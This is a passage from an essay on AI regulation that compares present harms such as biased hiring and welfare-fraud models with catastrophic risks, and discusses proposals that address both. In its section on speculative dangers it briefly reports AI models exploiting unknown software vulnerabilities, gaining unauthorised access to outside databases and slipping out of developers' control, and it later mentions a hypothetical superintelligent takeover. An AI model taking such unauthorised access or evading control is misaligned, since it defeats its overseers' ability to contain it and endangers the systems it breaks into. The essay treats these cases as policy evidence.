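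Learning from small harms also requires someone to notice them. Fischhoff gives the example of stress from a hazardous technology, which may cause a few more divorces and slightly worse heart disease. He warns that such effects can be intolerably large in total and still undetectable. The same could happen if hiring software slightly reduced millions of applicants' chances of being hired. Unlike a disaster, a diffuse harm may continue unnoticed for years unless the law requires someone to look for it.

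### Are the dangers still speculative?

Critics used to make the simpler objection that catastrophes, unlike present harms, were imaginary. Singer and colleagues write that some formerly hypothetical risks have since become "serious, documented concerns", citing models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

Cyberattacks by AI agents and developers losing control of those agents can therefore no longer fairly be called speculative. Harm on the scale that the state laws describe is still speculative, since the break-in at Hugging Face came nowhere near that scale. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen that kills thousands also remains a forecast. But forecasts can be well founded, and a government that waits for the first such attack before acting will be too late to prevent it.

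The critics now need a different argument, and Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch already make one in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025). They say they take both current and long-term risks seriously, but they would focus on making today's developers and users accountable instead of debating superhuman AI. This is a claim about priorities, so evidence that dangerous abilities exist does not refute it.

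### Value-laden is not the same as arbitrary

A rule is value-laden if it depends partly on a judgment about what matters. It is arbitrary if nobody can give a good reason for it, or if the reason given would support a different rule just as well. Laws against murder, for example, are value-laden but not arbitrary.

Rules about present harms also involve value judgments, so replacing a catastrophe law with a discrimination law would not remove such judgments from regulation. Colorado's 2024 act listed the traits that software may not discriminate on, and the EU's list of sensitive uses includes credit scoring but not selecting private tenants. Amsterdam had to decide what fairness meant before it could correct its welfare model.

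Most widely held moral views also support action on both kinds of harm. Someone who weighs good and bad consequences will want to prevent both large disasters and widespread fraud. Someone who believes in individual rights will object to discrimination and to reckless experiments that endanger strangers. The two may disagree about how to divide a limited budget, but if the government can afford both a rule on pathogens and a rule on benefits software, neither has to choose between them.

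The exact limit of 50 casualties is arbitrary, but this is fairly harmless, as it is with a voting age of 18. Any clear rule needs a number, and 49 or 60 would have worked as well. There are good reasons to treat mass casualties separately, so the choice to target deaths and major damage is not arbitrary.

An exclusion can still be arbitrary if lawmakers apply their reasons for it to some harms but not others. California's legislators applied the marginal risk argument inconsistently when they left out fraud, and Britain's government was similarly inconsistent when its institute dropped bias but kept manipulation. All such choices involve values, so a better test is whether lawmakers apply their reasons consistently.

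### Proposals to join the two concerns

Several authors have tried to resolve the dispute without settling the values behind it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it is a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed borrowing the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a policy without resolving their different reasons for it. Their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) adds that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into a near-term and a long-term camp.

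Algorithm audits are one suitable subject for such an agreement. A civil rights group may want auditors to look for discrimination, while a group worried about catastrophe wants them to look for dangerous abilities, but both need a law that gives outsiders access to the models. SB 53's supporters, who included labour unions and the Future of Life Institute, may have reached such an agreement. However, these agreements work best for general powers and procedures, and someone still has to tell the auditors what to test for first once they have access.

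*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends the ordinary tools of corporate risk management. A risk matrix plots each danger by likelihood and impact. In the paper's tentative version, human extinction caused by AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact. A government can then choose to tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (for example through insurance) or stop the activity that causes it. Companies do this routinely; a chemical manufacturer, for example, has to prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its whole business may have to change.

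The matrix would at least make people state their assumptions. But to place bias below extinction on the impact scale, someone has to compare a wrong done to a person with the loss of many lives, which is the disputed value judgment. Sætra and Danaher partly recognise this. They separate evaluating a particular risk from the politics of deciding which risks to discuss, and admit that focusing on certain risks privileges certain perspectives. They also expect some critics, who regard talk of extinction as a distraction or worse, to refuse to draw up a matrix with the other side.

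A more ambitious proposal treats present harms as a possible cause of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In the second type, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions and public trust, until a shock that society would otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

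If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should worry about diffuse harms, and a law that examines each incident separately could entirely miss how they combine to cause a collapse. Her account is a hypothesis that would be hard to test before a collapse happened. It also bases the importance of present harms on their contribution to collapse. But a wrongly rejected benefits claimant has a complaint whether or not the mistake weakens civilisation, and a society might be quite stable while treating a small minority badly.

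In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that AI safety has to include the social setting in which people build and use AI, and that technologists should not decide alone which risks count. The people affected often know about harms that experts overlook. Amsterdam's committee of welfare recipients, for example, asked the city to stop its fraud model more than a year before the city's own pilot led officials to stop it. Including more people would still leave the choice a value judgment, though, and a majority might care too little about a small group that an algorithm treats unfairly.
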